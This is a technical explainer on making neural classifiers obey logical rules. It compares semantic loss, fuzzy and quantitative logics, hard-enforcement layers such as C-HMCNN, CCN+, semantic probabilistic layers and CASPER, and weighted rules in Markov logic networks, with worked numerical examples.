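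Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss on MNIST with only 100 labelled pictures and the rule that each picture shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. The rule pushes the network to choose one digit for each unlabelled picture, though it contains no information about what any digit looks like. Choosing confidently seems to account for most of the gain, since accuracy reached 96.3% with a standard penalty on uncertain answers, which uses no logic. When every training picture had a label, the semantic loss made almost no difference (99.36% with it, 99.34% without).

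### What the semantic loss costs

Computing the sum in the semantic loss is #P-hard for arbitrary rules, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. For a HEX graph, the sum equals Z divided by a product that is easy to compute (25.45/82.62 in the example). The algorithm by Deng and colleagues can therefore compute this sum too, and the loss is quick to compute for the same graphs.

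For other rules, Xu and colleagues compile the formula into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. The program builds the circuit once. Computing the loss and its gradient then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For the rule that exactly one of n labels holds, this reduces the number of steps from about n² to about n.

However, a circuit can grow exponentially with the size of its formula. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop on combining neural networks with logic, describes this problem and ways to reduce the computation, such as sampling assignments or computing upper and lower bounds that tighten until a time limit is reached. Approximation is easier to accept in training, where a rough signal may be enough, than in a final check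 that must be exact.

### The dispute over independence

Multiplying the probabilities of separate labels assumes the labels are independent given the photograph. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) attributes overconfidence and difficult training to this assumption.

The paper's main example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. The semantic loss is then

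−log(1 − p(red) × p(green))

This is 0 only if one of the two probabilities is 0. To remove the loss, the network must therefore assign a probability of 0 to a particular lamp being on, even if the picture doesn't show which lamp is off. Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that the loss is 0 only when the network assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 to enough labels to guarantee that the rules hold, whatever the remaining labels are.

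For example, a blurred photograph might be equally likely to show a husky or a cat. The correct answer would put half the probability on "dog and husky" and half on "cat". Both assignments are legal, but a network that predicts each label independently can't express this distribution. If it gives each of the three labels a probability of 0.5, it spreads the probability evenly over all eight assignments. Half of those are illegal, so the loss is 0.69. Training can reduce the loss to 0 only by making the network certain about at least two of the three labels.

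The second problem arises when the solutions with zero loss are separate. If a song must be either "danceable" or "not danceable", the loss is 0 when one label has probability 1 and the other 0. A network that has settled on the wrong label can reach the right one only by passing through outputs with a higher loss.

Conditioning on the rules does make the labels dependent. If both lamps have a probability of 0.5, for example, conditioning gives "red", "green" and "neither" a third each. But van Krieken and colleagues argue that this doesn't help when training minimizes the semantic loss, because training pushes the network towards outputs that are already legal, which conditioning doesn't change.

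In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blame the overconfidence on missing negative examples. They represented each lamp with a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labeled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. When the training data included pairs that broke the rule, the network learned to recognize both digits almost perfectly. When every training pair obeyed it, the network classified both lamps as off in every picture.

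This remedy doesn't work for rules such as ¬(dog ∧ cat), because no photograph of an animal can be a counterexample to a true rule. But Faronius and Dos Martires also say that the 2024 analysis doesn't cover a common case, in which designers add the semantic loss to an ordinary loss. If similar blurred photographs are labeled "cat" half the time and "husky" the other half, the ordinary loss discourages certainty. The network's confidence then depends on the weight w and the number of labels.

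*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) replies that the test with lamps was too easy, because only one way of reading the digits fitted the data. The paper instead uses pairs of digits, each 0 or 1, labelled only by whether the two digits differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 fits these labels just as well as reading them correctly. In all 20 training runs, the network learned to predict whether the digits differed, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits, with high confidence.

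A model that treats the digits as independent can't represent uncertainty about whether they are swapped. If it gave each digit a probability of 0.5, the probability that the two digits differ would also be only 0.5. A network with one output for each of the four combinations learned to assign 50% to each of the two possible readings of a differing pair. However, van Krieken and colleagues had to change the loss as well, and they acknowledge that even such flexible models drift towards certainty under the usual loss.

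Both sides therefore agree that independence isn't the only cause of overconfidence. They still disagree, largely about which tasks are typical. Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice and say that the results about it hold wherever a designer makes that choice. The choice is still common, and *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes independent labels trained with the semantic loss as standard practice. An alternative is to average several models. If one outputs "dog and husky" and another outputs "cat", their average expresses the right doubt about the blurred photograph. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) likewise treats awareness of such ambiguity as a mixture of the possible readings.

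### Quantitative Linear Logic

Fuzzy penalties can lose their gradient where the network still has something to learn. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, address this by working with scores, which have no upper or lower limit, instead of truth values between 0 and 1. Each formula gets a number, and lower numbers are "more true". A value of 0 or less means that the formula holds. A label with score s has the value −s, "not" reverses the sign, and the other operations are

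a → b: b − a

a and b: (1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

Here p is a setting called hardness, not a probability. As p increases, the value of an "and" statement approaches the larger of its two parts' values, so the statement becomes about as true as its less true part.

In the running example, husky has the value −2 and dog −1, so husky → dog has the value −1 − (−2) = 1. The rule fails because husky scores 1 higher than dog. It holds exactly when dog scores at least as high as husky, which is the condition p(parent) ≥ p(child). With a hardness of 5, the exclusion rule has the value 0.48, so it fails too. Its gradient pushes the score for cat down with a strength of 0.92 and the score for dog with 0.08. The gradient here always changes both scores, whereas the Gödel norm would change only the score for cat.

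The gradient also continues after a rule holds, so training can build a margin of safety. Empty solutions are still possible, since lowering husky by 1 improves husky → dog as much as raising dog by 1. The wording of a rule also still matters. Repeating a statement, as in "dog and dog", changes its value by (log 2)/p, or 0.14 at a hardness of p = 5. Flinkow and colleagues cite a theorem that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable, because no operation can ignore repetition, give the same result however its inputs are grouped, and always respond to both inputs at once.

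They compared the logic with others on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and shoes. The rule was that the correct label for a piece of clothing must score higher than every footwear label, and the correct label for footwear must score higher than every clothing label. During training, a program searched for small changes to each picture that would break the rule, and the network was penalized for the worst change it found. Afterwards, a verifier tried to prove that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could break the rule.

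The verifier proved that the network obeyed the rule for 87% of the test pictures it checked when the network was trained with Quantitative Linear Logic, compared with 31% for DL2 (an earlier logic for training networks) and 19% for no logic. Accuracy was 85.2% with Quantitative Linear Logic and 87.4% with no logic. Testing by attack alone would not have shown the difference between the two logics, because attacks failed to break the rule for at least 99% of the pictures under both.

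On pictures of dice, where a network must predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, the verified share was only 15%. The next best logic reached 11%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations and say they can't yet fully explain why their logic does better.

### No guarantee on a new input

Training with any of these penalties can greatly reduce violations without eliminating them. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. Its outputs formed a valid path in 7% of test cases without the semantic loss and 70% with it. The share of completely correct paths rose from 6% to 29%, while the share of individual connections it labelled correctly fell from 86% to 83%. In a task of ranking four types of sushi, valid rankings rose from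 3% to 55%.

Violations remain for several reasons. The penalty is only one part of the total loss, so training may leave some violations in place if that gets more labels right. The penalty also measures violations only on the training inputs, and the network may behave differently on others. Even a proof from a verifier covers only the pictures it checked and small changes to them.

A small penalty doesn't guarantee a legal answer even on a single input, and guaranteeing one requires hard enforcement. Suppose a rule requires at least one of ten labels, and the network gives each a probability of 0.3. The chance that none holds is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the semantic loss is only about 0.03. But a threshold of 0.5 sets all ten labels to "no", which breaks the rule.

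## How can a network be made unable to break rules?

A hard-enforcement layer computes the final outputs from the network's scores, using a formula whose results always satisfy the rules. The formula depends on the rules, and it is very short for a plain hierarchy.

### Taking the maximum

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, introduce a layer for hierarchies as part of a system named C-HMCNN. It sets the output for each label to the largest value among that label and all the labels below it:

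output(A) = max h(B), taken over A and every label B below A

Here h(B) is the sigmoid output for label B. In the running example, the output for dog rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and husky stays at 0.88. A broad label can never have a lower output than a narrower label beneath it, so the hierarchy rules hold at every threshold.

Some earlier systems satisfied the same rule by using a minimum, which would lower the husky score to 0.73. The survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues describes another system, AWX, which predicts only the narrowest labels and infers the broader ones from them.

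The maximum causes a problem if training uses the ordinary loss. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz give an example in which the network outputs 0.1 for a broad label and 0.3 for a narrow one, and only the broad label is correct. This could be a photograph of a beagle, with 0.1 for dog and 0.3 for husky. The layer raises dog to 0.3 by copying the value for husky. The ordinary loss pushes husky down with a strength of 1.4 because the animal isn't a husky, but it also pushes husky up with a strength of 3.3 because "dog" is correct and its value comes from husky. Overall, training raises the network's output for husky and leaves its own output for dog unchanged.

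The problem gets worse in deep hierarchies, because every broader label can push the same wrong label up. With n correct labels above it, training lowers the wrong label's output only if that output is already above n/(n + 1). This threshold is 0.5 for one broader label and 0.91 for ten, so a wrong output of 0.88 for husky would fall if dog were the only label above it, but rise if there were ten.

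C-HMCNN avoids this with a matching loss:

- If label A is correct, its loss is −log max h(B), taken only over the *correct* labels among A and those below it.
- If label A is wrong, its loss is −log(1 − output(A)).

Husky is a wrong label for the beagle, so the loss does not use husky's value as the value for dog. Training pushes husky down with a strength of 1.4 and dog up with a strength of 10. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that this loss never pushes any label in the wrong direction.

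The network can still use its prediction for a narrow label to predict a broad one when that is easier. In a small demonstration, the narrow class was the set of points inside one rectangle, and the broad class was the set of points inside either of two. The network learned the broad class directly when the first rectangle lay inside the second. It relied on the narrow class for 85% of the points in the first rectangle when the two partly overlapped, and for all of them when the rectangles were apart.

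The maximum does not enforce exclusion rules, and it can make a conflict worse. In the running example, the outputs for dog and cat add up to 1.35 before the layer and 1.50 after it. At a threshold of 0.5, the network still labels the animal as both a dog and a cat.

### Rules with several conditions

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's system, CCN, extends the layer to rules with several conditions, some of which may be negative. In one of their examples, a medical image that shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part must show the lower abdomen.

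CCN gives each rule the value of its weakest condition, and a negative condition "not B" has the value 1 − output(B). The label on the right of the rule then gets the larger of its own value and the rule's. For instance, the driving rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist, which a HEX graph can't express, becomes

crossing ∧ ¬pedestrian → cyclist

Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for crossing, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.3 for cyclist. The conditions have values of 0.9 and 0.8, so the rule has the value 0.8, and the layer raises cyclist from 0.3 to 0.8.

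The designer could also have written the rule as crossing ∧ ¬cyclist → pedestrian. This form is logically equivalent, but it would raise pedestrian to 0.7 and leave cyclist at 0.3. The choice of form therefore determines which label the layer adds when the network's output is uncertain.

Using both forms together would be circular, since each label would depend on the absence of the other. CCN therefore requires the rules to be *stratified*, meaning that the program can sort the labels into levels so that a negative condition always refers to a label from an earlier level. For stratified rules, CCN finds the smallest set of labels that includes the network's own and satisfies the rules, in time proportional to the number of rules. Without this restriction, there may be several smallest sets or none, and the search can take exponential time.

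CCN can only add labels. If the network labels a cat "husky", the layer adds "dog", so the output has two wrong labels instead of one. This is also why CCN can't express ¬(dog ∧ cat). Every CCN rule ends in a label to add, so assigning every label satisfies all of them, but it would violate ¬(dog ∧ cat).

### Rules that can also remove labels

A successor, CCN+, accepts any rules in propositional logic. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes how it works. The designer puts the labels in a fixed order, and the program rewrites each rule so that it limits the last of its labels in that order. The layer then adjusts each label in turn to fit the ones before it.

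Suppose the order is dog, cat, husky. Dog comes first and keeps its value of 0.73. The exclusion rule limits cat to 1 − 0.73, so cat falls from 0.62 to 0.27. The hierarchy rule limits husky to the value of dog, so husky falls from 0.88 to 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the answer is "dog and husky", which satisfies both rules.

A different order shows why the program has to prepare the rules in advance. If the order is cat, husky, dog, both rules limit dog and nothing limits the other two labels, so cat would keep 0.62 and husky 0.88. Dog would then have to be at least 0.88 because of husky and at most 0.38 because of cat, which is impossible.

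To prevent such dead ends, the program removes the labels one at a time, starting from the end of the order, and keeps any rule about the remaining labels that follows from the rules involving the removed one. When it removes dog, it combines husky → dog with ¬(dog ∧ cat) to get ¬(cat ∧ husky). The layer can now lower husky to 0.38 before it reaches dog, and dog becomes 0.38 too, so the answer is "cat" alone.

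Both answers obey the rules, but the HEX model gives "dog and husky" a probability of 0.79 and "cat" only 0.06. Because CCN+ does not change a label once it is set, one mediocre score early in the order can override two better ones later. It therefore helps to put the labels that the network recognizes most reliably first.

### Compiling the rules into a circuit

Conditioning on the rules doesn't depend on an order of this kind, because it compares whole assignments. The HEX model does this for hierarchy and exclusion rules. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, do it for any rules in propositional logic:

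P(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(y) / Z(x)

Here q is a probability distribution that the network learns, and c(y) is 1 if the assignment y is legal and 0 if it isn't. Z is again the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An illegal assignment has probability exactly 0.

Both q and c are circuits of sums and products, like the ones for the semantic loss. For the running example, the circuit for the rules has two branches, one for pictures with a dog and one for pictures without:

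c = [dog] × [no cat] × ([husky] + [no husky])
  + [no dog] × [no husky] × ([cat] + [no cat])

Each bracket is 1 if the assignment matches it and 0 otherwise. If all three labels are "yes", [no cat] makes the first branch 0 and [no dog] makes the second 0, so c is 0. If only dog and husky are "yes", the first branch is 1 and the second is 0, so c is 1.

The same circuit can add up probabilities. If the program replaces each bracket with the matching sigmoid probability, the circuit computes

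0.73 × 0.38 × (0.88 + 0.12) + 0.27 × 0.12 × (0.62 + 0.38)

With unrounded inputs, this is 0.308, the same total probability as the four legal assignments had earlier. As with the junction tree, the program never has to list those assignments.

This shortcut works because of how the circuit is built. The parts of each product involve different labels, so the program can add up each part separately and multiply the results. The parts of each sum involve the same labels, which is why the circuit includes ([husky] + [no husky]) even though its value is always 1. No assignment makes both parts of a sum nonzero, so the circuit counts each legal assignment only once.

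If q treats the labels as independent, the layer gives the same probabilities as the HEX model. But q can also be a weighted average of several models that each treat the labels as independent, which can correctly represent the uncertainty about the blurred photograph that might show a husky or a cat.

Ahmed and colleagues also describe a version that needs only one circuit. The network outputs a weight for each part of each sum in c, and the weights within a sum add up to 1. For the blurred photograph, the two branches would each get a weight of 0.5. [husky] would get a weight of 1 in the first branch, and [cat] would get a weight of 1 in the second. Three free numbers can express any distribution over the four legal assignments here. Larger circuits usually have far fewer weights than there are legal assignments, so the designers copy parts of the circuit to make it more flexible.

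Training raises the probability of the correct assignment, and the program outputs the most probable assignment. When q contains several models, finding the most probable assignment exactly may take too long, so the program approximates it. The approximate answer is still legal because every assignment with nonzero probability is legal.

However, a mistake in the training labels can make the loss infinite. If someone labelled a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing and a rule forbids this, the network gives that combination a probability of 0. The designer has to fix or remove such examples before training.

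### Compiling an ontology

Many fields already have ontologies, which are formal descriptions of their concepts. These are often written in description logic, which can express rules about relations between things as well as about labels. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) turn such ontologies into circuits in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*.

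One example is a program that reads biographies of musicians. Under its ontology, no artist is a record label, only artists can influence or be influenced, and only artists sign to record labels. Fugazi and The Smiths are artists, and Dischord Records is a record label. The output "Dischord Records influenced The Smiths" therefore breaks a rule, even though both names may well appear near the word "influenced" in the text.

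A circuit needs a fixed list of yes-or-no variables, but an ontology can apply to any number of artists. The researchers therefore describe one pair of things at a time, in what they call a domino. Each half of the domino lists what is true of one thing, and the middle lists the relations between the two. For this ontology, a domino has 14 variables: six for each thing and two for the relations "influenced" and "signed to".

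The program first writes a formula for the dominoes that break no rule on their own. It then removes any domino that cannot be part of a larger consistent picture, for example because it requires another relation that no remaining domino allows. It repeats this step until nothing changes, which produces a circuit for the whole ontology. The designer can use this circuit in a semantic probabilistic layer for hard enforcement or in the semantic loss for soft enforcement.

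Lazzari and colleagues tested the semantic loss and the probabilistic layer on artificial data generated from a random ontology with ten classes and five relations. The networks had to classify two things and identify the relations between them. Across four versions of the data, an ordinary network gave consistent answers in 1% to 31% of cases. Training with the semantic loss raised this to 98% to 100%, and the probabilistic layer always reached 100%.

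The gap between soft and hard enforcement was much larger when the classes were known and the network only predicted the relations. The ordinary network was then consistent in 69% to 89% of cases, and the semantic loss made almost no difference. The probabilistic layer was again consistent every time. It handles known facts easily because the program can set those inputs of the circuit to their known values and find the most probable values for the rest.

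The method is still limited to small ontologies. The number of clauses in the formula grows exponentially with the size of the ontology, and some ontologies with at most 25 classes and 25 relations could not be compiled within ten minutes.

### Why exact probabilities are hard to compute

Compilation is slow for some rules because exact probabilities, like the semantic loss, require counting legal assignments. Suppose a network gives every label a probability of 0.5. All assignments are then equally probable, so the total probability of the legal ones is their share of all assignments, which is 4 out of 8 for dog, cat and husky. A fast way to compute this total for any rules would therefore also let us count the solutions of any logical formula quickly. Computer scientists consider counting solutions even harder than finding one, which is already a hard problem.

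Compiling rules into a circuit doesn't remove this difficulty, since the circuit can grow exponentially, but Ahmed and colleagues expect real rules to be easier. Such rules often repeat the same smaller problem, which the circuit has to store only once.

Rules stay easy to handle when fixing a few labels splits the rest into independent groups. In the running example, once dog is "yes", cat is fixed too, and the breeds no longer affect each other unless other rules connect them. Hierarchies with at most one parent per label stay easy for this reason, with or without a full set of exclusions.

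The difficulty also depends on what the layer has to compute. Exact probabilities become hard to compute when labels can have several parents, but C-HMCNN handles such hierarchies easily because it takes maximums instead of summing over assignments. CCN is also fast, because adding labels can always satisfy its rules and it never has to backtrack.

### Moving to the nearest permitted answer

CASPER, the 2026 system by Konathala and colleagues, also avoids counting. It works with variables that each take one of several values, such as a shape's colour, and the network gives each value a probability. If the most probable value is forbidden, CASPER changes the probabilities as little as possible to make a permitted value the most probable, an operation mathematicians call a projection.

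In the paper's example, a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3, a second colour 0.5 and a third colour 0.2. CASPER replaces the probabilities of yellow and the second colour with their average, then separates them by a small margin so that yellow is higher. With a margin of 0.01, yellow gets 0.405, the second colour gets 0.395 and the third stays at 0.2.

In general, let t be the most probable permitted value, and let k be the number of other values that are at least as probable as t, give or take the margin ε. CASPER gives t the new probability

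(sum of the old probabilities of t and those k values + kε) / (k + 1)

Each of the k values gets the same probability minus ε, and all other values stay the same. The formula can change more values than necessary. Suppose the only permitted value has a probability of 0.1 and the other two have 0.15 and 0.75. The formula gives all three about one third, but at the true nearest point the 0.15 stays the same and the other two become 0.425 each. Konathala and colleagues accept this because the formula is faster and always ranks the same value highest.

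When there are several variables, CASPER processes them in a fixed order, much as CCN+ does. Before training, a program removes the variables one by one from the end of the order and keeps the rules they implied, so that every variable will have at least one permitted value when CASPER reaches it. At each step, CASPER checks which values the earlier choices permit. If the network's top choice is one of them, CASPER leaves the network's output for that variable unchanged. Otherwise, it projects the output.

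Konathala and colleagues prove that CASPER's final answer is the same as taking the most probable permitted value at each step. The projection affects only the probabilities that accompany the answer. CASPER therefore shares the weakness of CCN+. If cat comes first in the running example, it is set to "yes" because its probability is 0.62, and the final answer is "cat" alone.

The preparation takes time proportional to

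(r + n) × k^(w + 1)

where r is the number of rules, n is the number of variables, and k here is the largest number of values that a variable can take. The *conflict width* w is the largest number of earlier variables that limit any one variable, including through implied rules. In the running example, w is 1 if dog comes first and 2 if it comes last. The order therefore affects the cost as well as the answer. The cost grows exponentially with w, but only in proportion to the number of variables if w stays small.

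### How far CASPER scales

Konathala and colleagues compared CASPER with other methods on maps from the video game Warcraft II, where a network must mark the shortest path between two corners. They stopped any method that took more than five seconds per training example. The table shows how often the marked squares formed a valid path.

| method | 12×12 grid | 30×30 grid |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 62.5% | 6.4% |
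| best approximate method that finished | 68.3% | 6.1% |
| semantic probabilistic layer | too slow | too slow |
| CCN+ | 100% | too slow |
| CASPER | 100% | 100% |

The rules allowed a path to visit the same square twice, so the researchers removed loops from every method's paths before scoring them. A valid path also doesn't necessarily have the lowest total weight, and on the larger grid only 12% of CASPER's paths did.

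The result for the semantic probabilistic layer depends partly on how the researchers wrote the rules. Ahmed and colleagues had used the layer on 12×12 maps from the same game, and all its paths were valid, compared with 57% for an ordinary network and 61% with the semantic loss. But they labelled the connections between squares instead of the squares themselves, and allowed only paths of length below 29. Konathala and colleagues described each path step by step, which evidently gave a much harder formula. The comparison shows that CASPER works with this description, but a specialist might find a description that suits the other layers better.

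CASPER was also tested on adding handwritten digits and on sudoku. It learned to add as many as 1,024 digits, and each pass through the training data took 240 seconds, about as long as the fastest approximate method took. The other exact methods could add two digits but were too slow for 16, the next size tested.

All three tasks are puzzles or arithmetic, with rules that link long chains of variables. The paper mentions class hierarchies as a use for CASPER but doesn't test them. Exact methods handle many hierarchies easily, so CASPER's speed may matter less there than on a large map.

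### Comparing the layers

The layers give quite different outputs for the running example, even when they agree on the answer. In this table, CCN+ and CASPER take the labels in the order dog, cat, husky, and the semantic probabilistic layer treats the labels as independent before it applies the rules.

| layer | dog | cat | husky | answer at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | dog, cat, husky |
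| C-HMCNN | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 | dog, cat, husky |
| CCN+ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | dog, husky |
| semantic probabilistic layer | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.79 | dog, husky |
| CASPER | 0.73 | just under 0.50 | 0.88 | dog, husky |

CASPER's answer is legal, but its numbers aren't consistent probabilities. Husky is still more probable than dog, and dog and cat add up to 1.23. At a threshold of 0.8, the answer would be "husky" without "dog". CASPER guarantees only that the top choices are legal together. The probabilistic layer is better for someone who needs to know how likely each label is, for example to decide which photographs a person should check. Its numbers are the network's probabilities, adjusted to follow the rules, though they are still only as good as the network's scores.

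The layers also differ in the rules they accept, the computation they need and the way they pass gradients back to the network.

| layer | rules | preparation | work for each input | gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-HMCNN | hierarchy rules | very little | one maximum per label | reaches only the label that supplies the maximum |
| CCN | stratified rules that add a label | sorting the labels into levels | proportional to the number of rules | reaches only the label that supplies the value |
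| CCN+ | any propositional rules | can grow exponentially | one pass through the labels | reaches only the label that sets the limit |
| semantic probabilistic layer | any propositional rules | can grow exponentially | proportional to the size of the circuits | reaches all the labels |
| CASPER | any propositional rules, including variables with many values | exponential in the conflict width | one pass through the variables | partly lost when it changes an output |

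CASPER loses part of the gradient because it averages. In the colour example, moving a little probability from the second colour to yellow leaves their average unchanged, so the output doesn't change and the network gets no signal that yellow should have been higher. Konathala and colleagues restore the signal by adding a penalty on the squared distance between the network's probabilities and the corrected ones, which pushes the network towards answers that need no correction.

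It is less clear whether a network has to train with its layer. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz argue that it should, and in their demonstrations with rectangles, adding the rules only after training sometimes made the results worse. Those networks had just four hidden neurons, so they could not learn every class well on their own. On the Warcraft maps, adding CASPER to an already trained network worked almost as well as training with it, and every path was valid.

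Konathala and colleagues also tried the reverse, training a network with CASPER and then removing the layer. Only 60.5% of its paths on the smaller grid were valid, slightly fewer than for a network that had never used the layer.

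## How are attribute rules and rules with exceptions handled?

The rules about dogs, cats and huskies hold by definition, and so do some attribute rules, such as the rule that a red traffic light is red. Others usually hold but have exceptions. For example, most taxis in New York are yellow, but many in London are black. Some attributes are also a matter of degree. Ding and colleagues describe an antelope as "sort of" furry, but less so than a grizzly bear.

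A rule that holds for a class can also fail for a particular photograph. Zebras have stripes, but a picture may show only a zebra's hooves below a fence. This picture breaks the rule zebra → stripes if the label "stripes" means that stripes are visible, but not if it means that this kind of animal has stripes. The network's only input is the picture, so its score for stripes will probably be low under either definition.

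### Recognizing animals from a description

Attribute rules can help a program recognize a class it has no pictures of. *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) proposed describing such classes by attributes they share with other classes. A program could learn "stripes" from tigers and "hooves" from horses, then recognize a zebra from a written description of its attributes.

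Their test collection, Animals with Attributes, has 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, traces the collection's table of 85 attributes to a 1991 study in cognitive science. The table describes each kind of animal, not each photograph, and includes properties that a picture rarely shows, such as "eats fish". *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) counts only 49 of the 85 attributes as visible.

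In the standard test, a program trains on photographs of 40 of the animals and sorts photographs of the other ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Researchers still use this design. *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2026), for example, divides the 50 animals in a newer set of 37,322 photographs in the same proportion.

Lampert and colleagues' method trains a separate classifier for each attribute. For each animal not seen in training, it looks up the animal's listed attributes and multiplies the probabilities that the photograph matches them, adjusting for how common each attribute is. It then picks the animal with the highest result.

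### Why strict rules did not win

Deng and colleagues ran the same test with a HEX graph. Each "yes" in the table became a hierarchy rule, such as zebra → stripes, and each "no" became an exclusion rule, such as ¬(zebra ∧ eats fish). The network trained only on the names of the 40 animals. It learned the attributes indirectly, because setting "zebra" to "yes" also sets "stripes" to "yes" and "eats fish" to "no".

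The HEX model reached a mean accuracy of 38.5%, compared with 40.5% for the earlier method. With newer image features from a deep network, it reached 44.2%, but this doesn't show that the rules helped, because the earlier method used the older features. Deng and colleagues called the result encouraging, since they had not designed the model for this task and had approximated part of the earlier method's calculation to save time.

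The mathematics suggests another reason why strict rules gave no advantage. Once one animal is "yes", the rules fix all 85 attributes, so the weight of that assignment is

e^(score of the animal + sum of the scores of its attributes)

If the unseen animals' own scores are equal, this ranks them exactly as multiplying separate sigmoid probabilities would. The earlier method did nearly the same thing, so both methods used similar information from the table.

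Both are also vulnerable to a single bad attribute score. Suppose a fence hides a zebra's stripes and the network gives "stripes" a score of −4. The zebra then becomes e⁴, or about 55, times less probable than an otherwise identical animal without stripes.

### Giving a rule a weight

A weighted rule makes exceptions less probable without forbidding them. The HEX model multiplies the weight of an illegal assignment by 0, while a weighted rule multiplies it by e^(−w), where w is the strength of the rule. At w = 0 the rule has no effect, and as w grows it approaches a strict rule.

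Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 2 for zebra and −1 for stripes. Under the rule zebra → stripes, only "zebra without stripes" is an exception. Its weight is e^(2 − w), while the other three assignments keep their weights of 1 for neither label, e^(−1) for stripes alone and e^(2 − 1) for both. Dividing by the total gives these probabilities:

| labels marked "yes" | w = 0 | w = 1.5 | strict rule |
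|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| stripes | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| zebra | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0 |
| zebra and stripes | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| **total for zebra** | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| **total for stripes** | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Under the rule that zebras have stripes, strong evidence for a zebra makes stripes more probable, and weak evidence for stripes makes a zebra less probable.

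The difference between strict and weighted rules is much larger when the stripes are hidden. If the score for stripes falls to −4, the strict rule cuts the probability of zebra to 0.12. With w = 1.5 it is still 0.64, and the most probable assignment is a zebra without visible stripes, which is correct for this picture. A single rule of weight w can lower the score for zebra by at most w, however low the score for stripes is, while a strict rule can lower it without limit.

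### Markov logic networks

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, developed weighted rules into a general model. A designer writes rules in first-order logic, which can apply one rule to many objects, and gives each rule a weight. The probability of an assignment y is

P(y) = (1/Z) × exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(y))

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(y) is the number of times the rule holds, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula rewards each rule that holds, whereas the zebra example penalized each rule that failed. The probabilities are the same, because Z changes by the same factor. The network's scores fit in too, as the weights of one-label rules such as "zebra", which change with every photograph.

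The penalty grows with each exception. If a photograph contains three zebras and two seem to have no stripes, the rule fails twice, and the penalty at w = 1.5 is a factor of e³, or about 20.

With no other evidence, the weight has a simple meaning. The probability that a zebra has stripes is then

P(stripes | zebra) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

which is 0.82 for w = 1.5. A designer who knows that 90% of taxis are yellow could therefore start with a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Richardson and Domingos warn that this correspondence breaks down when several rules share labels, as they usually do. They recommend writing down how often each rule should hold and fitting all the weights together.

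Weighted rules can contradict each other. If "taxis are yellow", "taxis are black" and "nothing is both yellow and black" were strict rules, nothing could be a taxi. A Markov logic network can use all three and favour the colour whose rule has the higher weight. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), which combines these networks with neural classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs, also notes that Markov logic networks tolerate imperfect or contradictory knowledge.

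Richardson and Domingos compared strict and weighted versions of the same rules on a database about a university department. Four volunteers from the department wrote 96 rules, such as "each student has at most one advisor". Each system trained on four research areas and predicted who advised whom in the fifth, with each area taking a turn as the test. The researchers scored each system from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked true pairs above false ones.

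The strict rules scored 0.059 and the weighted rules 0.215. The strict rules contradicted each other, so the researchers had to use the assignments that broke the fewest of them. The weighted version also had the advantage of learning its weights from data, but data alone does not explain the gap, since a simple statistical method that learned from the same data without the rules scored 0.054. Even with weights, adding rules that a program had found automatically lowered the score to 0.152, or to 0.011 if the program had started from the volunteers' rules.

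### Weighted HEX graphs

Deng and colleagues left relations such as "taxi is mostly yellow" as an open problem, because their fast algorithm depends on dropping illegal assignments from the sum. If exceptions have a probability above 0, no assignment can be dropped. Ding and colleagues accepted the larger sum and replaced the 0 for a broken edge with a number q between 0 and 1.

They then rewrote the graph as an Ising model, which physicists devised to study magnets. Each label y is +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each assignment has an energy, with lower energies being more probable. For an exclusion edge between labels 1 and 2, the energy is

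u × y₁y₂ + u × y₁ + u × y₂

This energy term equals 3u if both labels are "yes" and −u in the other three cases. Probability is proportional to e^(−energy), so breaking the rule multiplies the probability by q = e^(−4u). An Ising strength of u is therefore the same as a rule weight of w = 4u. Hierarchy edges work the same way with different signs.

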